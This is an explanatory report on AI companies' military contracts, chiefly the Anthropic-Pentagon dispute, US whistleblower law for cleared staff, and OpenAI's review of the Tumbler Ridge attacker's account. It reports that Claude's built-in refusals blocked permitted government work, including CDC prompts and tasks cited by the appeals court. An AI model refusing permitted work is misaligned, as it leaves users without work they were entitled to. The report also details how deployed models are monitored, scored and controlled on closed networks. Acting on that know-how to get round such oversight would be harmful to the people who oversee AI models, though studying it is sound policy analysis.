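Whistleblower laws were unlikely to help the protesters, because the protesters had revealed nothing hidden and were objecting to a contract that Google had announced three years earlier. Whoever gave reporters the internal advice on Nimbus did reveal confidential facts, without disrupting anyone's work. Protection for that disclosure would depend mostly on what the documents showed and who received them, and going to a newspaper is often riskier than going to a regulator.

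On December 7, 2026, two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care and other travel. Citing internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower, they alleged that the company's servers in the Netherlands handle security and login for the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Some permit holders allegedly have to send a selfie with their location to prove that they have returned to the West Bank.

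Microsoft replied that it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud "for data protection reasons," but that it would answer regulators' questions. The campaigners also rely on European data protection law, which they want the authority to use to find out what the app does. The Irish regulator was already waiting for Microsoft's answers to a separate complaint about the app. Microsoft's shareholders were due to vote the next day on a proposal, backed by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for a report on the risks of data centers in countries with human rights problems.

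Outsiders have less power to investigate Nimbus. Only Israeli courts have jurisdiction over the contract, and Google and Amazon agreed to build data centers in Israel partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised shareholders to reject an independent audit of how the company checks whether military and surveillance uses of its technology contribute to human rights abuses. By May 2026, Israeli defense units had reportedly moved much of their cloud computing from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Microsoft's contract with the Defense Ministry was due for renewal at the end of that year, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue it on a smaller scale.

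## Language models on classified military networks

When journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could check its own billing records and emails. A company whose language model runs on a classified American network can check much less, because the government or a contractor controls the computers. Companies rarely describe these arrangements in public, but Anthropic had to in 2026, when it sued the Pentagon and one of the courts asked how its models worked once the military had them.

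### How a model gets onto a closed network

People on an air-gapped network can't send prompts to Anthropic's servers, so the supplier has to install the model on that network. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, explained the steps in a court declaration, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats his account as undisputed.

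Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and takes no further part in installing it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise the tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Users get the model only after the Pentagon approves it.

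The installed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it remotely. To improve it, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before it replaces the old one. Anthropic therefore has far less information about the installed copy, and far less control over it, than it has with its ordinary service.

| | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude on a closed Pentagon network |
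|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Approved reviewers can read some of them, for example after an automated flag | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Automated monitoring | Detects harmful activity and sometimes blocks it | Gives prompts risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and blocks nothing |
| New versions | Anthropic decides when to release them | The Pentagon tests and approves each one |
| Stopping a user | Anthropic can close the account | Anthropic has no means of doing so |
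| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it | It is only a term in a contract |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with an appeals court in Washington, states that there is "no back door or remote kill switch." Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But in the California case, the government produced no evidence against Ramasamy's account and stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model.

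Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, listed ways the company might still affect a model after delivery, including through its engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access to an installed model, and that they would work under the Pentagon's supervision.

Anthropic still has one kind of influence over Claude on a closed network, through the model's training. If the company has trained Claude to decline certain requests, a copy on that network will decline them too. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, refuses to work with classified material less often than the public version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

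A model trained to refuse harmful requests can respond only to the information in the prompt. A request to summarize a thousand messages may look the same whether the senders are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Anthropic's safety team can't review flagged chats from these networks, so its staff have to rely on what a customer, a contractor or a journalist tells them.

### The two uses Anthropic refused to permit

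American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 through other companies' platforms, including that of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. In *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave intelligence analysis and simulation as examples of the work in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

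The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026, for example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without meaningful human control.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an *"any lawful use" clause*, which lets a government customer use a system for any purpose the law allows. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

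Anthropic thought its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. Better models could eventually resolve that objection. Anthropic objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that, Amodei told the Pentagon, "existing law was not written to address." For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and a model could combine such records for millions of people. A promise to obey the law would not do much to prevent this if the law did not prohibit it.

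### A question about a military operation

In early 2026, news reports linked Claude to American military operations. The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says* mentioned Claude's alleged use to identify bombing targets in Iran. Anthropic could not have checked such reports by looking at Claude's activity.

Sometime before the end of February, an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon supplier of operational software on Claude's use in an operation. Michael later said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. The California court, which called this "the Operation Incident," could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the ethics of the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

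Since Anthropic can't read the prompts, the executive must have learned of the use from another person or the press. The executive only asked about it, but Michael cited the question in the four-page memorandum that justified treating Anthropic as a threat to national security. He wrote that the company's leaders had questioned a use that their contract clearly permitted, "during a time of active military operations." A commander who relies on a supplier could reasonably worry about such a question, but other companies could also learn from the episode that even asking is risky.

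### The "supply chain risk" designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, even though the second threat implied that the Pentagon needed it.

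Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban on contractors.

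The formal letter arrived on March 4 and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. On the morning of March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here."

### Rulings in two courts

The Pentagon issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress wrote both laws to deal with saboteurs and spies, and to Anthropic's knowledge the government had never publicly used either kind of designation against an American company.

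In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied the law. She reasoned that openly refusing a contract term is very different from secret sabotage. She also noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed using its new Mythos model, which made little sense if officials feared the company would sabotage its software.

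The appeals court in Washington, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. It called Anthropic's likely loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and was reluctant to manage military purchases during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed the designation in June and kept it.

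On September 25 the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarizes the majority's reasons. Restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

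The two courts disagree about the government's motives as well as the law. The California ruling has strong support on what Anthropic can do to a running model, because the government did not contradict Ramasamy there. The Washington majority pointed to refusals that Anthropic had built in before delivery. Such refusals can be a serious problem for a soldier with an urgent task, even if nobody intended sabotage. But the Pentagon's own tests should catch many of them, and the Pentagon could have bought another model without calling Anthropic a threat.

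On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The case was still open in November.

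### Should a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." There is a serious argument behind this. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that limit what they may do, but nobody elects an AI company. A commander who plans an operation around a tool also needs to know that it will work and that its supplier will not object halfway through.

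Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Phoning a company for permission is a poor way to make decisions in a battle. Anthropic denied that it had ever wanted a role in approving operations and proposed contract language that ruled one out. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond the usage policy.

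The Pentagon's argument is strongest against a supplier that decides case by case during an operation. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agree on beforehand, because the Pentagon can refuse the limit and buy from another company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. But if the few companies with the best models all insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have no comparable alternative, and the companies would have real power over military policy even without a kill switch.

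Anthropic's defense also exposed a weakness in its policy. The company showed that it had no veto partly by establishing that it could not see or control how officials used its models. If officials broke one of the two bans, Anthropic might never find out.

The bans could still help, because an analyst or a contractor's engineer who knew about them could recognize a forbidden use and object. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the same person would have to show that the government was breaking the law, which is much harder, especially if the relevant legal advice is classified. The Pentagon was determined to remove the bans, which suggests that officials thought the bans mattered, though they may have cared more about the principle than about either banned use.

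### OpenAI's and Google's contracts

The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's $200 million contract, and OpenAI then agreed to provide its technology to the military, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The agreement covered the Pentagon's classified network, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported.

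OpenAI said its contract had safeguards, including safety software around the model and a role for its own cleared staff. It later renegotiated some of the terms, and an employee resigned over the deal. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the safety software as "safety theater." He was not a neutral critic, since he wrote the memo within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, as OpenAI, a rival, was announcing its agreement.

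How useful the safety layer is depends on who receives its warnings and who can change its settings. Claude Gov already had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but nobody at Anthropic could see the scores. If OpenAI's cleared staff can see such warnings, they will know more about military use than anyone at Anthropic did, even if they can't tell their uncleared colleagues.

Google's classified contract of April 2026 seems to leave the company with less control. It reportedly includes limits on use, but these do not bind the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful operations and must change its safety filters when the government asks. The limits might still influence a conscientious official, but an employee who discovered that one had been ignored would have no breach of contract to report.

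### The Google letter

About 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work. They warned that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them," and argued that refusing all such work was the only guarantee against them.

Google went ahead with the contract. The signers made up less than 1 percent of its staff. The successful petition against Project Maven in 2018 had drawn thousands of signatures. It is unclear how many employees knew about the contract, and some at Google DeepMind had not heard of the letter. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people would have objected if they had known.

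Staff at other AI companies had more information about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, because the disputed terms were public. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology's dangers. They didn't need classified information to make this argument, because both the contract term and the punishment were public.

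### Is refusing all classified work the only guarantee?

The letter's warning about knowledge and power was accurate. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, a specific ban in its contract and a strong interest in what the military did with Claude, but it still couldn't directly see how anyone used the model. A company can't be certain from its own records that nobody is misusing its model on a closed network.

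But refusing classified contracts doesn't guarantee that a company's technology stays out of classified work. The Pentagon also buys products from contractors, some of whom build Claude into their software or use it to write their code. An AI company would have to restrict these contractors and cloud resellers too, and check whether they complied. Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government failed for this reason. An AI company would also have no control over models whose weights it had published.

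Refusing also does more to keep a company out of work it objects to than to protect potential victims, because the military can use another supplier. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within days, and the Pentagon continued Maven without Google. If the replacement model is less reliable or has weaker safeguards, the people at risk could be worse off. But a refusal can slow a project or draw public attention to it. Employees are also entitled to care about what they personally help to build, so someone can reasonably decline to work on a system for autonomous weapons even if she is sure that a competitor will build it.

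A ban on all classified work would also end uses that most employees would probably support, such as defending military networks against hackers. The signers might answer that they can't tell these uses from harmful ones once the model is on a classified network. That is a good reason to want someone with access to the network who can tell them apart.

### Who could watch from the inside

Company staff with security clearances are the most obvious candidates for noticing harms on classified networks. An engineer who works with a military team might notice the team using a model for a task the model does badly, and could say so at once. But need-to-know rules still limit what she sees, and the customer assigns her tasks. If the Pentagon can choose which systems she sees and end her access, she is poorly placed to act as an inspector. A contract could give a few cleared reviewers, separate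 from the engineers who help the customer, a defined right to examine samples of how the model is used.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, are better placed in some ways because they can examine classified records and do not depend on the supplier for their jobs. However, they usually look into a problem after it has happened, and may not know where to look unless somebody complains. They also investigate wrongdoing, waste and abuse by the government's standards, so if a contract allows any lawful use, an inspector general has no particular reason to object to a lawful use that the company's employees find appalling.

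Congress can question officials in closed hearings and change the law, but the Anthropic case suggests that it may not be well informed. One of the two supply chain laws required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. The California court found that he sent six identical notices without any such discussion. Establishing this took a lawsuit, which Anthropic could afford.

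If Congress restricted the mass analysis of Americans' data, the restriction would apply to Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models alike, because "any lawful use" clauses permit only what the law allows. The Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers, as it could with a supplier's own policy. A law would also address the complaint about unelected executives, since elected legislators would set the limit. But Congress is slow, and someone would still have to detect violations on networks that few people can see.

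Contracts can help with detection. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, and a contract could have the Pentagon pass the scores and the highest-scoring prompts to an inspector general or to the cleared reviewers. Even a monthly count of prompts that seemed to involve Americans' personal data would help a reviewer decide where to look. The Pentagon could keep such counts classified if it worried that they might reveal the pace of operations. The scores would miss a harmful project that someone had divided into innocent-looking requests, so reviewers would also need to talk to users.

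The supplier can also use the next model as leverage. An installed copy doesn't improve while competitors' models do, so the Pentagon will want a replacement before long. The company can then ask how officials used the old model and refuse to supply a new one if the answers are unsatisfactory. Withholding a new model doesn't interrupt an operation, and each replacement gives executives a chance to ask the questions that their staff cannot. But the government could respond by threatening to compel the company to deliver, as Hegseth did in February.

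## How staff with security clearances can report wrongdoing

An engineer with a security clearance may be the only person at her AI company who sees what a military customer does with the company's model. If she sees something illegal, she can take classified evidence to certain officials, and her employer is not allowed to punish her for it. She could lose her job or go to prison if she tells the wrong person, even if everything she says is true.

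A *protected disclosure* is a report for which retaliation is illegal because its content, its recipient and the person making it all meet a whistleblower law's conditions. An employee doesn't have to be right, but she needs a *reasonable belief*, meaning adequate grounds for what she reports. Her rights depend heavily on which agency her company's contract is with. The National Security Agency (NSA) and three other intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department, so two engineers who both work on Defense Department contracts may be covered by different laws.

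| Rules | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Contractors' staff, outside intelligence work | Gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking related to a contract; a specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, government auditors, contract overseers, law enforcement, courts, company staff who handle misconduct | Reinstatement, damages, a lawsuit |
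| Intelligence contractors (50 U.S.C. 3234) | Staff of contractors to agencies such as the CIA and NSA | Any breach of federal law; mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger | Supervisors, responsible managers at the agency or company, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the congressional intelligence committees | Review inside the government |
| Security clearances (50 U.S.C. 3341(j)) | Federal employees and contractors' staff | Much the same as for intelligence contractors | Supervisors, the contracting agency's managers, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence | An appeal inside the government, with damages up to $300,000 |
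| "Urgent concern" complaints | Intelligence agencies' employees and contractors | Serious abuses in intelligence activities | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | The intelligence and clearance rules above |

### Defense and intelligence contractors

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives contractors' staff the strongest remedy. An engineer who thinks her company has punished her for reporting wrongdoing has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Pentagon can then order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, damages and legal costs. If the Pentagon refuses, or has not acted 210 days after her complaint, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. She cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract.

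The section does not cover anything she discovers while working for an intelligence agency. It also has no procedure for handling classified evidence. She may report to any member of Congress, for example, but the member's staff may not have clearances, so she would first have to arrange a secure way to deliver the report.

The rules for intelligence contractors, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, cover more kinds of wrongdoing. The engineer can report a breach of any federal law, whether or not it relates to a contract, and mismanagement does not have to be "gross." But the section leaves enforcement to the president and does not mention a right to sue. Once she has exhausted the agency's own process, she can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's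 *Making Lawful Disclosures*. Even if she wins, the agency only has to consider the reviewers' recommendation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024).

Both laws also prohibit a company from retaliating even if an official asks it to, unless the official had the authority to give the instruction and left the company no choice. That exception could matter to a company with one very large customer.

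Congress may remove this exception. In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, which would stop officials from requesting reprisals, let intelligence contractors' staff use the stronger remedies in section 4701, and protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract, according to the text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The House passed its own version in July, which left out intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. On November 30 the House debated the Senate's bill, with amendments, and postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

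### Retaliation through a clearance

A customer can end an engineer's work by taking away her security clearance. Without it, she can't do her job and may not find another in the same field. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code therefore forbids officials to use clearance decisions as retaliation. It also covers decisions about whether someone needs to know particular information, so quietly removing her from one program could count as retaliation.

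She has 90 days to appeal, but she cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year if the agency says it needs the time to investigate, which could leave her unable to work for that long. The agency wins if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision anyway, and reviewers must give "the utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat. She can appeal once more, to the Director of National Intelligence, but the section gives her no way to take the case to court.

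The clearance rules list managers at the contracting agency as recipients of protected reports, but not the contractor's own ethics office or lawyers. An engineer who reports only inside her company may therefore have less protection for her clearance than for her job. Reporting to an inspector general is safer for both her clearance and her job.

### Taking an "urgent concern" to Congress

Since 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies have had a formal way to bring classified complaints to Congress. An "urgent concern" is a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about one, or a reprisal for reporting one. A difference of opinion about public policy doesn't qualify. The procedure has strict deadlines:

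1. The engineer complains to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible.
2. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, she can go to the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency, through the inspector general, and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

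The procedure failed in 2019, when an intelligence official complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees after consulting White House lawyers. The Justice Department then advised that he did not have to forward it. The inspector general separately told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it on September 25. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole authority to decide which complaints are urgent.

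### Why telling the wrong person can be a crime

These laws restrict what employers and agencies can do to a whistleblower, but they do not let her give classified information to the press. Section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to anyone "not entitled to receive it." Subsection (d) applies to people who hold the information lawfully, and subsection (e) to people who hold it without authorization. Both also prohibit keeping documents the holder should have handed over. If a whistleblower discloses information from memory, prosecutors must show she had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

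Section 798 covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, including much of what the NSA does. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. Neither section has an exception for disclosures in the public interest, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that they meant well.

A colleague without a clearance is just as much "not entitled" to the information as a journalist, and one who has a clearance but no need to know may not be entitled to it either. The engineer also puts the listener at risk, because a listener who repeats the secret may break the law too. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring a case over one conversation at work, but the engineer could easily lose her clearance.

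### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, tried nearly every official channel. After the September 11 attacks, he told his superiors and the agency's inspector general that the NSA was wasting money on a data-analysis program called Trailblazer and had rejected a cheaper program with better privacy protections. He also gave information to congressional investigators and to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose 2004 report supported much of the complaint about waste.

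Drake later contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Five were for keeping national defense documents, and the others were for obstruction and false statements. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges just before the trial in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, and the judge sentenced him to probation and community service.

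Prosecutors argued that officials can't decide for themselves which secrets to take home. Drake's defenders thought the government was punishing him for embarrassing the NSA. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that the office had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department. If so, Drake became a suspect partly because he had used the proper channel. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that whistleblowers should be able to sue when someone deliberately exposes them.

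When Drake complained, the 1998 law gave him a route to Congress but no specific protection from reprisal. Today the NSA could not lawfully fire him for his reports to the inspectors general or the intelligence committees. But the newer laws would not stop prosecutors from charging him over papers in his home, so a whistleblower should leave documents where they are and tell the inspector general where to find them.

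### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists many classified documents, including a secret court order for the phone records of millions of Americans. He said contractors had no protection if they reported wrongdoing through official channels.

Snowden was largely right about the protection. Contractors could use the 1998 procedure, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they had no specific protection from reprisal for doing so until January 2018. President Obama's 2012 directive on intelligence whistleblowers did not mention contractors, yet in August 2013 Obama cited it as evidence that Snowden had had other options. Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA said it found only an email from him asking about legal authorities.

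Better protection might not have helped Snowden much, because the officials who would have received his complaint already knew about the phone records program. A secret court had approved it, and the government had briefed the congressional intelligence committees. An inspector general could easily have told him that the program was legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized the program, in a lawsuit that depended on the court order he had leaked.

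This is a strong argument for disclosing the phone records program, but Snowden took much more. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and many concerned defense programs of great interest to foreign adversaries. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and offenses under sections 793 and 798. Russia gave him asylum. The protections Congress added in 2018 would not cover his disclosures to journalists either.

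### A cleared engineer sees an unlawful use

Suppose an AI company's model runs on a closed military network under a contract that bans mass surveillance of Americans. While fixing a slow search tool, an engineer with a clearance sees that a military unit is using the model to compile files on thousands of American protesters. The unit has collected their private messages without legal authority.

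Section 4701 protects her if she reports this to a member of Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general or the official who oversees the contract. The inspector general is probably the best choice, because that office can receive classified evidence and obtain the unit's records itself. She should include dates and the location of the logs in her report, write it on a system approved for the information, and take no copies home.

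She can also tell the company's lawyers, but she can give the details only to someone with the right clearance and a need to know. She can tell anyone else that she has a concern about a contract and needs to speak to a cleared lawyer.

If the unit belongs to the NSA, the intelligence rules apply, and she can also file an urgent concern. Either way, she keeps her protection even if the unit had legal authority, as long as she reasonably believed it didn't. Section 4701 protects disclosures but not refusals, so she is less secure if she refuses to finish fixing the tool. S. 4631 would protect a refusal if the order would require her to break a law related to the contract.

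### The same use, but lawful

Now suppose the unit bought its data legally from commercial brokers. The files are just as intrusive, and the contract still bans them, but breaching a contract is not necessarily illegal.

She could call it an abuse of authority, which Section 4701 defines as an "arbitrary and capricious" use of authority that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or the successful performance of a contract. Ignoring a limit the Pentagon agreed to might qualify. But if the commander had a military reason and a lawyer's approval, the decision would be hard to call arbitrary, and the inspector general might find nothing to correct. If the unit belonged to the NSA, her report of an "urgent concern" could be rejected as a disagreement about policy.

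The engineer's own company is more useful here because it is a party to the contract. A cleared manager can tell the Pentagon's contracting officer about the breach and ask the unit to stop. The company may hesitate to do this, especially after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is also unclear whether the law would protect the engineer if her managers retaliated against her for the report. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by appointing a cleared person to receive such reports and promising in writing not to retaliate.

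If the contract instead allows any lawful use, the unit has not broken it. The engineer can still raise objections with her managers or ask to leave the project, but she has no violation to report.

### A colleague who only suspects

A colleague without a clearance, who hasn't seen the classified files, knows only that the company wants the model to better match American names and addresses across messy records, and that the request came from the team that handles military contracts. The work could be for surveillance or for sorting out veterans' benefits.

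She should not ask the cleared engineer to confirm her guess, because an honest answer could be a crime. She can ask her manager what the feature is for and whether the contract limits its use. She can also ask the company to have a cleared lawyer or reviewer look into it. This is better than no review, though that person may be able to tell her only that someone has checked.

She can also contact the Pentagon's inspector general herself. Section 4701 covers contractors' staff whether or not they have clearances. It requires a reasonable belief, and a hunch may not amount to one. She will have a better case if she describes what she knows firsthand, such as the wording of the request, its date and the team that sent it, and says which part is a guess. The inspector general can then examine classified records that she has no access to.

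## OpenAI staff and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user. They had the user's own messages, so they did not have to guess at a downstream harm from a customer's name or an odd technical request. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

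### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

Jesse Van Rootselaar, then 17, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal* article that revealed the debate. OpenAI said its automated systems flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Staff then read the messages.

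Some OpenAI staff thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, The Standard reported. The leaders decided not to. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police (O'Leary, 2026).

Under OpenAI's test, the company would not refer an account to the police if its user seriously intended to kill people but had not chosen a place or a date, because the threat would be credible but not imminent. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the leaders applied the test sensibly, because none of the June messages were public when Mother Jones (2026) examined the case in April.

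Later accounts of the chats were more disturbing. In September, *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). Some of this material may date from after the ban, so it does not show what the reviewers read in June.

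After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed it, and the company found the account only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed five students, an education assistant and herself.

### From a flag to a police report

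OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation now reaches the police:

1. Automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including earlier conversations. The reviewer can dismiss it, find a violation that leads to a ban, or ask for a closer look.
3. Investigators assess the few most serious cases against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
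4. If the company finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," it notifies the police.

OpenAI's policy was less definite in August 2025, two months after the ban. It authorized a small team of reviewers to ban accounts but gave them no stated power to report users to the police. OpenAI wrote only that "we may refer" a case to the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

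The two sides in the lawsuits that followed disagree about who made the decision in June. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. They say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

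Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in such decisions. In one complaint, the plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief," meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Kwon's denial is specific, but he did not tell NPR who had made the decision. The company's emails could probably show whether Lehane was involved, if the cases get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

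### What a reviewer who disagrees can do

A reviewer who thinks her managers are wrong can't freely report a user to the police herself. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality and data protection requirements, so she would probably break the company's rules by sharing a user's name or messages without permission. Privacy laws in the United States and Canada generally allow a company to disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but they leave that decision to the company and give employees no separate right to overrule it. Whistleblower laws would give her little protection because they mostly cover reports of an employer's wrongdoing, and the danger here came from a customer.

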